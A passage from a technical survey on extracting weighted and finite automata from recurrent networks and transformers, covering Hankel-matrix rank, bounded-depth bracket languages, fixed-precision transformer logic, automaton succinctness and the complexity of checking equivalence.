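No two of these rows are equal, even after dividing each by its first entry. But from the third row on, each row equals the previous row minus a quarter of the row before that, for every number of 1's and in every column. The rows for prefixes that end in 0 are multiples of the first row. Every row is therefore a linear combination of the first two, so the matrix has *rank* 2.

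The number of states in the smallest weighted automaton for f equals the rank of f's Hankel matrix, by a classical theorem. If an automaton has r states, its row vector after reading u has r entries, and f(uv) is a weighted sum of those entries with weights that depend only on v. Every row of the Hankel matrix is therefore a linear combination of r fixed rows. Conversely, suppose r rows of the Hankel matrix generate all the others. Extending the prefix of each of these rows by one symbol gives another row, and the coefficients that express these new rows in terms of the original r form the automaton's transition matrices.

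A second example is the function f(w) = #a − #b, the number of a's in w minus the number of b's. Since f(uv) = f(u) + f(v), the row for a prefix u is the row for the empty string with f(u) added to every entry. The prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on therefore have different rows, but the rank is 2. Two states are enough to keep this unbounded count. The state vector starts at (1, 0), and one matrix turns (1, x) into (1, x + 1) for each a, while another turns it into (1, x − 1) for each b.

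L* can learn weighted automata if the row of each extension only has to be a combination of existing rows, rather than equal to one of them. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) shows that each counterexample raises the rank of the table by one, so learning ends when the table's rank reaches that of the Hankel matrix. For the two-state source, one counterexample is enough. With only the column ε, the rows of ε and 1 are equal, and the one-state hypothesis gives the string 11 probability 1 instead of 3/4. Adding the column 1 separates the two rows, and the next hypothesis is exact. *An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) describes a learner for deterministic weighted automata, but such an automaton would still need infinitely many states for this source.

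Among networks that only accept or reject, weighted automata can represent only those that finite-state machines can already represent. If such a network's Hankel matrix has finite rank r, some r columns determine every row. The entries in those columns are all 0 or 1, so there are at most 2ʳ different rows and therefore finitely many Nerode classes. The language of balanced brackets has infinitely many Nerode classes, so its Hankel matrix has infinite rank.

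Weighted automata are also harder to check than DFAs. We can still test exactly whether two of them are equivalent, since automata with r and s states are equivalent if they agree on all strings shorter than r + s. But no algorithm can decide for every weighted automaton whether some string has a weight above a given limit.

### Extracting weighted automata from recurrent networks

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) applied weighted L* to LSTMs that assign each string a number (*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*). A trained network's outputs are slightly noisy, so hardly any row of the learner's table is an exact linear combination of others. The learner therefore ignores deviations below a threshold, which it lowers if it receives the same counterexample again.

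The search for counterexamples uses a fitted function that maps the network's state vector to the automaton's row vector. The search favours strings that lead to unexplored regions and stops following a string once it has examined more than M others that lead to nearly the same place. A larger M makes the search more thorough. The search may not end if the vectors stay widely scattered.

The experiments used random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and outputs between 0 and 1, and each network was trained on 9,000 strings from one of them. With M = 5, the extracted automata had a mean squared error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ against the networks, a typical error of about 0.02. A plain breadth-first search did equally well in about the same time. The fitted function helped when the training strings excluded certain patterns, because the breadth-first search then spent time on strings the network had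 not been trained to handle. The extracted automata usually had a few times as many states as the originals. For example, they averaged 38.2 states when the originals had 20 states and an alphabet of 15 symbols.

Okudono and colleagues also trained a network on a function with infinite rank. The function assigns 1 − (1/2)ᴺ to a string with balanced brackets of maximum depth N, and 0 to any other string. The extracted automaton recognised brackets to depth 1 when the search parameter M was 5, and to depth 2 when M was 15. As with DFAs, the depth depended on the search effort.

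### Belief states inside transformers

The matrices also give a quantity to look for inside a network: the *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. It equals the weighted automaton's row vector divided by the sum of its entries. For the two-state source, it is (1/(n + 1), n/(n + 1)) after n 1's. A network that stored these two numbers could predict the source perfectly without a separate state for each n.

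In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such vectors in small transformers. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), it has uncountably many predictive states, too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

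Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They recorded its *residual stream*, the vector of 64 numbers that the layers update at each position, for every possible input of the length the network could read. Using linear regression, they found a plane in this space in which the vectors reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004 in the final layer. The pattern remained when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, so the regression had not imposed the shape. The pattern emerged gradually during training.

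Different belief states of Mess3 give different probabilities for the next symbol, so these results might only show that the network represents those probabilities. A second source, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol but not for later ones. No single layer of the transformer represented the belief states well, but all layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31), so the network evidently kept information that it would need only for later predictions.

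Shai and colleagues cite two projects from a June 2024 hackathon. In one, Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks trained on both sources. In the other, Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, although training produced one in these experiments.

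The regression shows that the belief states can be read from the network, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses them to make its predictions. Because the inputs had bounded length, the experiment covered only finitely many points of the fractal and cannot show that the network would keep making finer distinctions. The sources also had only three to five hidden states. For natural language, the researchers expect belief states to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store them only in compressed form. They also note that a hidden Markov model for balanced brackets needs an infinite chain of hidden states. A state vector with finitely many numbers therefore cannot hold a separate probability for each hidden state, and because the Hankel matrix has infinite rank, no weighted automaton can reproduce the source exactly.

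## Limiting the nesting depth

If nesting depth is limited, balanced brackets form a regular language, so there is an exact finite automaton for an extraction procedure to find. But that automaton may be far too large to write down, and a network trained on shallow brackets may have learned a different language.

### One state for each stack

Dyck-(k,m) is the set of correctly nested strings with k types of bracket in which no prefix has more than m unclosed brackets. Like Dyck-k, it has one Nerode class for each sequence, or stack, of unclosed brackets and one for strings that already contain an error. In Dyck-(k,m), however, a stack holds at most m brackets. There are kⁱ stacks of height i, so the smallest DFA has 1 + k + k² + ... + kᵐ states for the stacks, plus one rejecting state. With k = 2, there are 15 stacks for m = 3 and 2,047 for m = 10. An opening bracket is added to the top of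 the stack, and the matching closing bracket removes it. Any other closing bracket leads to the rejecting state, as does an opening bracket when the stack is full. The only accepting state is the one for the empty stack.

### How a small network stores the stack

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, asked how many units a recurrent network needs for Dyck-(k,m). A general method for turning a DFA into a network uses one unit for each pair of state and symbol, or on the order of kᵐ⁺¹ units, whereas their networks store the stack itself.

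The LSTM version divides its memory into m slots, with the bottom of the stack in slot 1. When an opening bracket arrives, the input gate opens only for the first free slot, so the network writes the bracket there. When a closing bracket arrives, the forget gate clears only the highest occupied slot. After "([", for example, slot 1 contains "(" and slot 2 contains "[". A "]" then clears slot 2. The output gate hides every occupied slot except the top one, which determines the closing bracket that may come next.

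A simple recurrent network has no gates and multiplies its state by the same matrix whatever the symbol. It therefore needs two copies of the slots. At each step, one copy receives the stack with room for a new bracket, and the other receives the stack with its top bracket removed. The current symbol then adds a large negative number to every unit in the wrong copy, which sets that copy to zero.

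A slot could use one unit per bracket type, but a binary code is much shorter. However, the output layer can only compute weighted sums, and a sum over the positions where 01 has a 1 gives the same result for 11. Hewitt and colleagues therefore append the complement of each code, so that 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. Each code now shares two 1's with itself and at most one with any other code. With some constant units that simplify the readout, a slot takes 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The LSTM needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units in total, and the simple network needs twice as many, 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m.

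| Language | Stacks | LSTM units |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2,3) | 15 | 6 |
| Dyck-(2,10) | 2,047 | 20 |
| Dyck-(8,10) | 1.2 billion | 80 |
| Dyck-(128,5) | 34.6 billion | 100 |
| Dyck-(100,000, 3) | about 10¹⁵ | 150 |

However a recurrent network computes its next state, the kᵐ strings of m opening brackets must all lead to different state vectors. A network with d units of p bits each has at most 2^(pd) state vectors, so d must be at least (m log₂ k)/p. For a fixed p, both constructions are therefore within a constant factor of this minimum.

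The last row of the table is Hewitt and colleagues' example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 bracket types and a practical depth limit of 3. The general method would need about 10²⁰ units for this language. The DFA has fewer states, about 10¹⁵, but with 200,000 symbols its transition table would have 2 × 10²⁰ entries. L* would need a separate access string for every state. Although the target is well defined and the rule for the language fits in a sentence, extraction would therefore be infeasible even with a perfect network and an error-free teacher.

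Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) point out in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* that this gap between network and automaton has little to do with nesting. They extend the construction to other machines with a bounded stack, as long as the stack changes in a suitably simple way. One of their examples is a model that predicts the next symbol from the last few. If it uses the last ten symbols, and the alphabet has 26 letters, the automaton has 26¹⁰ states, about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, but those ten symbols can be stored in 50 bits, at five bits each.

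### Looking up the stack with attention

A transformer can find the top of the stack without storing the stack. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives two constructions.

The first uses *hard attention*, in which each head copies from the single position with the highest score. In every layer, each unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched brackets on its left and right, and neighbouring brackets that form a pair cancel. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses the example (())(()()). The first layer matches the three innermost pairs, which leaves ()(), and the second matches the rest. A depth of m takes m such layers, plus one that checks whether any bracket is unmatched or of the wrong type, so the number of layers sets the depth limit.

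The second construction needs only two layers with ordinary attention. As in the counting transformers described earlier, the first layer computes the depth d divided by the position i. Layer normalisation removes the divisor by turning the pair d/i and (m + 2 − d)/i into a direction that depends only on d. In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth, which is the top of the stack. After "([]", for example, the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")".

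Each position then needs a number of values that grows only with log k, not with m log k as in a recurrent network. But the precision has to grow with log n, where n is the length of the input. Yao and colleagues prove that hard attention needs precision that grows at least this fast, even for a depth limit of 2. According to *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026), a temporal logic that can refer to the past and to the immediately preceding symbol can define the brackets of depth 1 but not those of depth 2.

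### From probabilities to a language

Hewitt and colleagues study networks that predict the next symbol, so they need a rule for which strings belong to a network's language. For a threshold ε above zero, a string belongs to the language if the network gives every symbol in it, and its end, a probability of at least ε given the preceding symbols. A threshold on the probability of the whole string would be unsuitable, because that probability approaches zero as strings get longer, even for correct ones. A network *generates* Dyck-(k,m) if some ε gives exactly that language. In their constructions, ε = 1/(2(k + 1)) works, because every permitted symbol has a probability above this threshold and every forbidden one has a probability below it.

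The language depends on the threshold ε. Suppose a model with one type of bracket opens a bracket at depth d with probability 1/2ᵈ⁺¹, and otherwise closes one or, at depth 0, ends the string. With ε = 0.1, the model's language is the balanced strings of depth 3 or less. The limit is 6 with ε = 0.01 and 9 with ε = 0.001. All three languages are regular, but only because the threshold limits the depth. The strings with positive probability form Dyck-1, which is not regular.

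If ε is small enough, an LSTM's language contains every string. Hewitt and colleagues note that this is true of all models that end in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. In exact arithmetic, a softmax never outputs zero, and an LSTM's output vector is bounded, so every symbol's probability is at least some fixed minimum.

There may also be no ε that gives the intended language. In Hewitt and colleagues' training data, each type of opening bracket has a probability of 1/(2k) whenever the stack is not full, which is about 0.39% for k = 128. If a trained network gives opening brackets this probability but gives some forbidden symbol 0.5% after a correct prefix, any threshold low enough to admit the brackets also admits the forbidden symbol.

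### Training on shallow brackets

Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives, for k = 2, 8, 32 and 128, each with m = 3 and m = 5. The training strings had up to 84 symbols for m = 3 and up to 180 for m = 5, and the test strings were up to twice as long. After 20 million training symbols, the error was below 10⁻⁴ for every language. For Dyck-(128,5), the training data covered only about 0.03% of the possible stacks, and 69% of the stacks in the test data were new. The networks therefore can't simply have memorised a list of automaton states.

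However, this error rate measures only whether the network picks the right type of closing bracket. A prediction counted as correct if the network gave the right type more than 80% of the probability it assigned to all closing brackets. The test did not check whether the network ends strings only when the stack is empty, or whether it avoids opening a sixth bracket while five are still open. Hewitt and colleagues left these checks out because a counter can handle them and LSTMs are known to count. But trained counters drift, as earlier sections showed, so I would not assume that the networks get these right. The evaluation also used no threshold ε, so the results do not show that the networks generate Dyck-(k,m) in the theorem's sense.

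Yao and colleagues also scored closing brackets. They trained transformers on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. Transformers that received position i as a single number proportional to i stayed nearly perfect. Those with either of two standard position encodings did well up to 700 symbols but failed to generalise to longer strings. Across 16 languages with up to 128 bracket types and depth limits up to 15, the transformers that used the single number scored above 94% on longer strings, while LSTMs fell below 80% on three of the largest languages. But Yao and colleagues allowed at most 50 units, and Hewitt and colleagues' construction would use 200 to 300 for these three languages, so the comparison covers only small networks.

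A stricter test counts a string as correct only if the network predicts exactly the right set of possible next symbols at every step. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) applies this test to networks trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols with a depth of at most 10. The test strings had the same depth limit. The table gives the percentage of test strings counted as correct, by length.

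| Bracket types | Network | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 | 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | LSTM | 99.9 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| 2 | Transformer | 99.9 | 92.1 | 36.3 |
| 3 | LSTM | 99.7 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| 3 | Transformer | 90.1 | 48.9 | 6.4 |
| 4 | LSTM | 99.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 |
| 4 | Transformer | 94.4 | 49.3 | 5.6 |

The depth limit clearly helps LSTMs. Without it, they were right on only 51% to 75% of the strings of 52 to 100 symbols. But even with the limit, their scores fall as strings get longer. Longer strings may also stay near depth 10 for longer, so length may not be the only cause. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the transformers failed because they were given position encodings they had not been trained on. This explanation fits Yao and colleagues' results.

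Even with better position encodings, transformers trained on short strings of depth-limited brackets can fail on longer ones. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories of transformers with experiments. The six theories that apply to brackets of bounded depth all classify them as easy. When the training and test strings had the same length, transformers learned brackets with a depth limit of 4 at every length tried, up to 256, for both one and two types of bracket. Altabaa and colleagues then trained 135 models per language on lengths up to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, using three model sizes, nine position encodings and five random starts. None of the models trained on depth-limited brackets met the standard of 90% at every length. One of the 135 models trained on a single type of bracket without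 a depth limit did. A single success in 135 is weak evidence that unlimited depth is easier, but the experiment shows that a depth limit does not guarantee correct behaviour on long strings.

The contrast with Yao and colleagues is partly due to scoring, because Altabaa and colleagues also require the whole sequence to be right. If a network has a 99% chance of getting each of 128 closing brackets right, independently of the others, it has only a 28% chance of getting them all right.

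### Limiting depth and limiting length

Dyck-(k,m) is regular because it restricts the *ideal* language to depth m. But anyone verifying a network must work with the strings the network itself accepts, and the subset of those in which the number of open brackets stays between 0 and m need not be regular.

For example, suppose a network for two types of bracket tracks the depth with one counter whose steps are slightly wrong. Both opening brackets add 1, but ")" subtracts 0.99 and "]" subtracts 1.01. The network accepts if the counter ends less than 0.5 from zero. In strings made up only of the pairs "()" and "[]", the depth never exceeds 1. After i "()" pairs and j "[]" pairs, the counter is at 0.01(i − j), so the network accepts exactly when i and j differ by less than 50. Prefixes of 0, 100, 200, ... "()" pairs all lie in different Nerode classes, because if we append as many "[]" pairs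 as one prefix has "()" pairs, the network accepts after that prefix and rejects after all the others. No DFA therefore accepts the same language as the network, although four states are enough for Dyck-(2,1). On strings of these pairs, the network makes its first error at length 100.

In fixed-precision arithmetic, the counter eventually stops and the language becomes regular again, but with far more than four states. The falling scores in the experiments above show that the trained networks' languages differ from Dyck-(k,m) on long strings. They do not show whether the networks erred in this way, since the errors might follow a regular pattern.

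A length limit avoids this problem because it leaves only finitely many strings, but the automaton can become very large. If a network handled two types of bracket perfectly at any depth, an automaton that agreed with it on all strings of up to 360 symbols (the longest in Hewitt and colleagues' tests) would need 2¹⁸¹ states, or about 3 × 10⁵⁴. An automaton for Dyck-(2,5) needs only 64 states, however long the strings are.

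The gates in Hewitt and colleagues' hand-built networks are fully saturated, so the same stack produces the same memory contents however long the string is, and the small automaton is exact at every length. Establishing this for a trained network would require showing that its state vectors for a given stack do not drift as strings get longer. Bhattamishra and colleagues read the depth of the stack from an LSTM's memory with 100% accuracy, and they could also recover the stack's contents on strings of up to 150 symbols. This shows that the information is present at those lengths, but not that it remains on longer strings.

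### Who sets the limit

In a training set, the program that generates the strings sets the nesting limit m. Hewitt and colleagues' program, for example, always closes a bracket once the stack is full. An unfinished run of L* added about one level of nesting per round, so the time limit determined m. With the threshold rule, m can depend on ε.

Trained networks do not seem to have a definite depth limit m. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on brackets up to depth 15 and tested them on five sets of increasingly deep strings. Accuracy declined gradually in both, although less in the transformers. The accuracy of an automaton with a depth limit would drop abruptly once strings exceeded that limit, so any choice of m describes such a network only roughly.

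Most researchers justify a small m by pointing to human language. Hewitt and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both cite a 2007 study by Fred Karlsson, which reported that sentences rarely contain clauses nested more than three deep. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) takes m = 3 from the same study for clauses in "Standard Average European" languages. Hewitt and colleagues add that people find deeper nesting hard to understand. Yao and colleagues mention work suggesting that conversation and narrative nest more deeply than single sentences, but they still expect a fairly small limit.

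This is a good argument for studying Dyck-(k,m) as a model of what networks learn from ordinary text. It helps explain why LSTMs handle grammar well even though they fail on deeply nested brackets. Svete and colleagues caution that bracket languages of bounded depth leave out ambiguity and dependence on context, which are also part of human language.

The rarity of deep nesting in sentences is a much weaker argument for limiting the depth when verifying a network. Anyone can still give the network a deeply nested input, and program code often nests more than three levels deep.

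## Limiting precision and context length in transformers

In practice, every transformer runs with a fixed number of bits per number and a maximum input length. With either limit, even a transformer that counts by averaging can be exactly equivalent to a finite automaton, although that automaton may be far larger than the network.

### When a weight of 1/n rounds to zero

A head that counts by averaging gives each of n positions a weight of 1/n. In a number format that has eight bits after the binary point and rounds down, the smallest positive number is 1/256. The weight is then 2/256 for every n from 86 to 128 and 1/256 for every n from 129 to 256, so it no longer determines the exact length of the prefix. From n = 257 on, every weight is zero, and the head outputs 0 whatever the prefix contains. The two-layer bracket network described earlier accepts if both of its averages are 0, so in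 this format it would accept every string of more than 256 symbols.

Any fixed-precision format limits how many positions can receive nonzero attention weight. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) bound this number by 1 divided by the smallest positive number the format can represent. The bound is about 17 million positions in the 16-bit format float16 and about 7 × 10⁴⁴ in the 32-bit format. When attention is spread equally over n positions, each weight is 1/n, and float16 starts to round the weights for neighbouring lengths to the same value much earlier, at around 1,500 positions.

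### A logic with one past operator

Using this limit, Li and Cotterell showed that such transformers recognise exactly the languages that a small temporal logic can define. Their transformers have fixed precision, ordinary softmax attention, no position encodings and strict causal masking, so each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself.

A formula in this logic is true or false at each position of a string. The simplest formulas test which symbol is at the position, and "and" and "not" combine them. The only other operator is P, for "past". P(ψ) is true at a position if ψ is true at some earlier position. A string satisfies a formula if the formula is true just after the last symbol. For example:

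- P(a) defines the strings that contain an a.
- P(b and P(a)) defines the strings in which some b comes after an a.
- P(a and P(a)) defines the strings with at least two a's.
- P(b and not P(true)) defines the strings that start with b, because only the first position has nothing before it.

Further nesting gives "at least three a's", "at least four a's" and so on. The logic can therefore count up to any fixed threshold, but no single formula can count without limit.

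To translate a transformer into the logic, Li and Cotterell write a formula for each value that each number in the network can take, since a fixed number format has only finitely many values. Most steps in a transformer involve a single position, so a formula can list the inputs that lead to a given output. Attention also adds up numbers from many positions, but counting up to a threshold is enough to compute both of its sums. The softmax denominator has no negative terms, and its rounded sum stops changing once there are enough positive terms. In the weighted average, only a limited number of terms have a nonzero weight.

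In the other direction, a transformer can store the truth value of each formula in its own coordinate. For P(ψ), a head attends equally to all earlier positions where ψ is true. It should output 0 only if there are none, but it also outputs 0 if there are so many that the weights vanish. A second layer corrects this error by attending only to earlier positions where ψ is true and the first head still worked. There is a limit to how many such positions can exist, so the second head's weights do not vanish. The table shows Li and Cotterell's example, in which a head can attend to only one position:

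| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ and first head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at positions 4 and 5, where two earlier positions satisfy ψ. The last row is correct everywhere.

Most transformers in use let each position attend to itself as well, which makes them slightly weaker in this setting. They cannot recognise the strings that start with bb, because an average over one b is the same as an average over two. In Li and Cotterell's test on this language, the best network reached 100% accuracy with strict masking, which stops a position from attending to itself, and 95.8% without it.

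### Automata that never return to a state

A DFA is *partially ordered* if it never returns to a state after leaving it, although it may stay in one state for many symbols. Li and Cotterell prove that the logic defines exactly the languages whose smallest DFA is partially ordered.

The language (ab)*, which consists of repetitions of ab, is the bracket language of depth 1 if a opens a bracket and b closes it. Its smallest DFA moves back and forth between "no open bracket" and "one open bracket", so the language lies outside the class. Li and Cotterell's proof also shows that a formula that nests P at most K deep cannot distinguish K copies of ab from the same string with another a at the end. With K = 1, for example, a formula can test only which symbols occur, and ab and aba contain the same symbols. C-RASP can define brackets up to any fixed depth, but it assumes that precision inside attention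 grows with the input. Without that growth, transformers of this kind cannot recognize even the depth-1 language.

Such a transformer can still recognize (ab)* correctly on all strings up to some length n. It then alternates between accepting and rejecting as it reads ababab..., so its smallest DFA must change state at every symbol. Because this DFA never returns to a state it has left, it needs at least n + 1 states. If the transformer is correct up to 10,000 symbols, its smallest DFA has more than 10,000 states, whereas (ab)* itself needs only three.

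To test the theory, Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They trained 15 networks per language, with five random starts and three learning rates. The table shows the best accuracy for some of the languages.

| Language | Definable with P | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with b | yes | 100% |
| Some b after an a | yes | 100% |
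| (ab)* | no | 87.7% |
| Brackets, depth 2 | no | 83.4% |
| aⁿbⁿ | no | 83.3% |
| Ends with b | no | 64.8% |
| Contains ab | no | 62.1% |
| Parity | no | 52.1% |

The best LSTM scored 100% on every language. The transformers scored 100% on all five of the definable languages tested and on none of the others, as the theorem predicts. But rounding, the mechanism in the theorem's proof, cannot explain the failures, as Li and Cotterell acknowledge, because the networks used 32-bit numbers and 500 positions are far too few for the weights to vanish. Something about training must have kept the networks from using the precision they had.

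### What position encodings and local attention add

Most transformers have position encodings, and one bit of position information is enough to recognize (ab)*. If the encoding marks each position as odd or even, the network can check that every a is at an odd position, every b is at an even one, and the end marker is at an odd one. Li and Cotterell describe position encodings in general as extra tests on position numbers added to the logic.

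In practice, the usual encodings do not provide this test reliably. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* notes that an exact odd-even test needs encodings with rational periods, which the standard versions lack. Its experiments again used training strings of up to 40 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Neither sinusoidal nor rotary encodings overcame the limits of ordinary attention, and they often made results worse. Transformers with position encodings that score well on shallow brackets near their training lengths may therefore score worse on much longer strings.

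Position encodings can also make a fixed-precision transformer's language non-regular. The standard sinusoidal encoding includes the sine of the position number. Using only the sign of sin n, which takes a single bit, a network could accept a string of n a's exactly when sin n is positive. The accepted lengths never settle into a repeating pattern, so no DFA accepts the same strings. Fixed precision, which always makes a recurrent network finite-state, therefore does not guarantee the same for a transformer whose position encodings never repeat.

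Local attention, in which a head attends only to the last k positions, solves (ab)* more directly. With k = 1, it adds a second operator to the logic, Y(ψ), which is true if ψ is true at the previous position. Three conditions then define (ab)*: every b comes directly after an a, no a comes directly after another a, and the string does not end in a. Transformers generalised perfectly to 500 symbols on this language when half their heads had a window of 1 and the others attended to the whole prefix.

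The transformers failed on brackets of depth 2, as the theory predicts. Inside a long run of ababab..., the depth may alternate between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2. The neighbouring symbols are the same in both cases, and so is the set of symbols that have occurred before. Widening the window does not help by itself, because a head that averages over the last k positions may detect a symbol without showing exactly where it was. Language models in use also have position encodings and many layers, which can compensate for this. For each of three types of position encoding, the best model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, combined global heads with heads that had a window of 1. The paper describes this experiment as a sanity check, since the models and the dataset were small.

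### Small transformers with enormous automata

Every regular language has a finite automaton that recognises it exactly, but the automaton's size may grow much faster than the network's. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers with *unique hard attention*, the hard attention described earlier with ties broken by choosing the leftmost or rightmost position. The chosen position always has a weight of 1, however long the input is. These transformers recognise only regular languages, but more of them than the softmax transformers above, including (ab)* and balanced brackets up to any fixed depth.

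Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the smallest DFA for such a transformer can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size. In one family of transformers, the size grows only polynomially with n, but the smallest DFAs have at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is about 10⁷⁷ for n = 8.

The proof uses counters written in the input. Suppose a transformer accepts only strings whose cells are numbered in order, such as 000x#001y#010z# and so on up to 111. At each #, a head finds the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. With n bits per number, there are 2ⁿ cells, but the network needs to compare only n bits at a time.

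These cells can form a row that holds a 2ⁿ-digit binary number, with one digit per cell. The next row repeats the cell numbers and must hold the next binary number. Checking a cell's digit requires the carry from its left neighbour and the digit from the cell with the same number in the previous row. An attention head can find that cell if it scores each earlier cell by how many bits of its number match and chooses the rightmost cell with the top score. The transformer can therefore accept only inputs whose rows count from 0 to 2^(2ⁿ) − 1. Bergsträßer and colleagues obtain the same growth by encoding the steps of a Turing machine as a tiling puzzle.

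The table gives the length of the only accepted string in the simplified version, assuming each cell holds its n-bit number, one symbol for both the digit and the carry, and a #.

| n | Cells per row | Rows | Length of the accepted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 962 billion |

A DFA that accepts any string at all accepts one shorter than its number of states, because removing the loops from an accepting path leaves a path that visits no state twice. The DFA for n = 3 therefore needs more than 10,240 states. A recurrent network with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ state vectors, so it needs at least 2ⁿ bits to match the transformer. Transformers can therefore be exponentially smaller than equivalent recurrent networks and doubly exponentially smaller than equivalent automata.

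The automaton can be at most doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate every transformer of this type into a temporal formula of at most exponential size, and a standard construction turns that formula into an automaton at most exponentially larger again. They state that this upper limit holds for all fixed-precision transformers. The lower limit applies only to hard attention, and they leave softmax attention to later work.

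Transformers are correspondingly hard to verify. For DFAs, checking whether an automaton accepts at least one string and whether two automata are equivalent takes polynomial time. For hard-attention transformers, both problems are *EXPSPACE-complete*, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for them takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one string is easier if its heads attend only to earlier positions and always choose the leftmost of those with the highest score. These transformers recognise the same languages as formulas that use only P, and a nondeterministic algorithm can solve the problem for them in exponential time.

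The counting transformers are an unusual worst case for extraction. The first hypothesis of L* would be a one-state automaton that rejects everything. For n = 3, this automaton misclassifies only one string, which is 10,240 symbols long. Many language models can read a string of that length, but random sampling would almost never find it, so a teacher that samples strings would accept the hypothesis. An exact teacher would find the string, but only by solving the equivalence problem, which is EXPSPACE-complete.

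A regular target thus guarantees that L* with an exact teacher would finish and that equivalence is decidable, but the resulting automaton may be too large to store or take too long to learn. These are worst cases, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence on whether training produces such compact transformers as mixed. They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters, since these may be easier to verify. A small extracted automaton is still useful if it is exact, but we shouldn't expect the automaton to be small just because the network's language is regular.

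### Lengths that settle whether two networks agree

Moore showed that two DFAs are equivalent if they agree on all strings up to a certain length. Yang and colleagues ask whether such a length also exists for two transformers, and whether an algorithm can compute it from the sizes of the networks.

In the logic with only P, if two formulas disagree on any string, they disagree on one with at most k symbols, where k is the number of different subformulas of the form P(ψ) they contain between them. Once P(ψ) becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the string, so the set of true subformulas can grow at most k times. This set is all one needs to remember while reading the string, so deleting every symbol that does not enlarge it leaves the final result unchanged. For example, P(b and P(a)) and P(a and P(a)) have three such subformulas between them, and they disagree on ab.

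A DFA can also use the set of true subformulas as its state, so it has at most 2ᵏ states. This DFA is partially ordered because the set never shrinks. It may have a huge number of states, but it changes state at most k times on any string, so the shortest string that reveals an error can be much shorter than one would expect from the number of states.

Translating a fixed-precision transformer into the logic can make the description exponentially larger. Yang and colleagues prove that strings of exponential length are enough to distinguish any two such transformers of a given size, and that strings this long are necessary in the worst case. They can be necessary because a program can store a large threshold in few bits. For example, a program that accepts every string with at least 2³⁰ a's needs only about 30 bits for the threshold, but on strings shorter than about a billion symbols it gives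 the same answers as a program that rejects everything.

If precision inside attention grows logarithmically with input length, transformers have the power of C-RASP. As described earlier, no such length is computable for C-RASP. Yang and colleagues show that this is true even for programs of depth two, which correspond to two-layer transformers. For one layer, they cite a result by Chen and colleagues that the length is computable and polynomial in the largest constant in the program.

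Equivalence is decidable exactly when there is a computable bound on the length of the shortest string that separates two inequivalent programs of a given size. Given the bound, an algorithm can compare two programs on all strings up to that length. Conversely, if equivalence is decidable, an algorithm can go through the finitely many pairs of programs of a given size, skip the equivalent pairs and search for a string that separates each remaining pair. The length of the longest string it finds is the bound.

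The bound for fixed precision therefore makes an exact teacher for L* possible, in contrast to recurrent networks with unlimited precision, but testing every string up to the bound is still impractical. Even if a small network had a bound of only 1,000 symbols, there would be about 2 × 10³⁰¹ strings of that length or less over a two-letter alphabet. For a network with thousands of weights, an exponential bound would be far larger. An equivalence check that covers all strings would have to analyze the weights or a formula derived from them.

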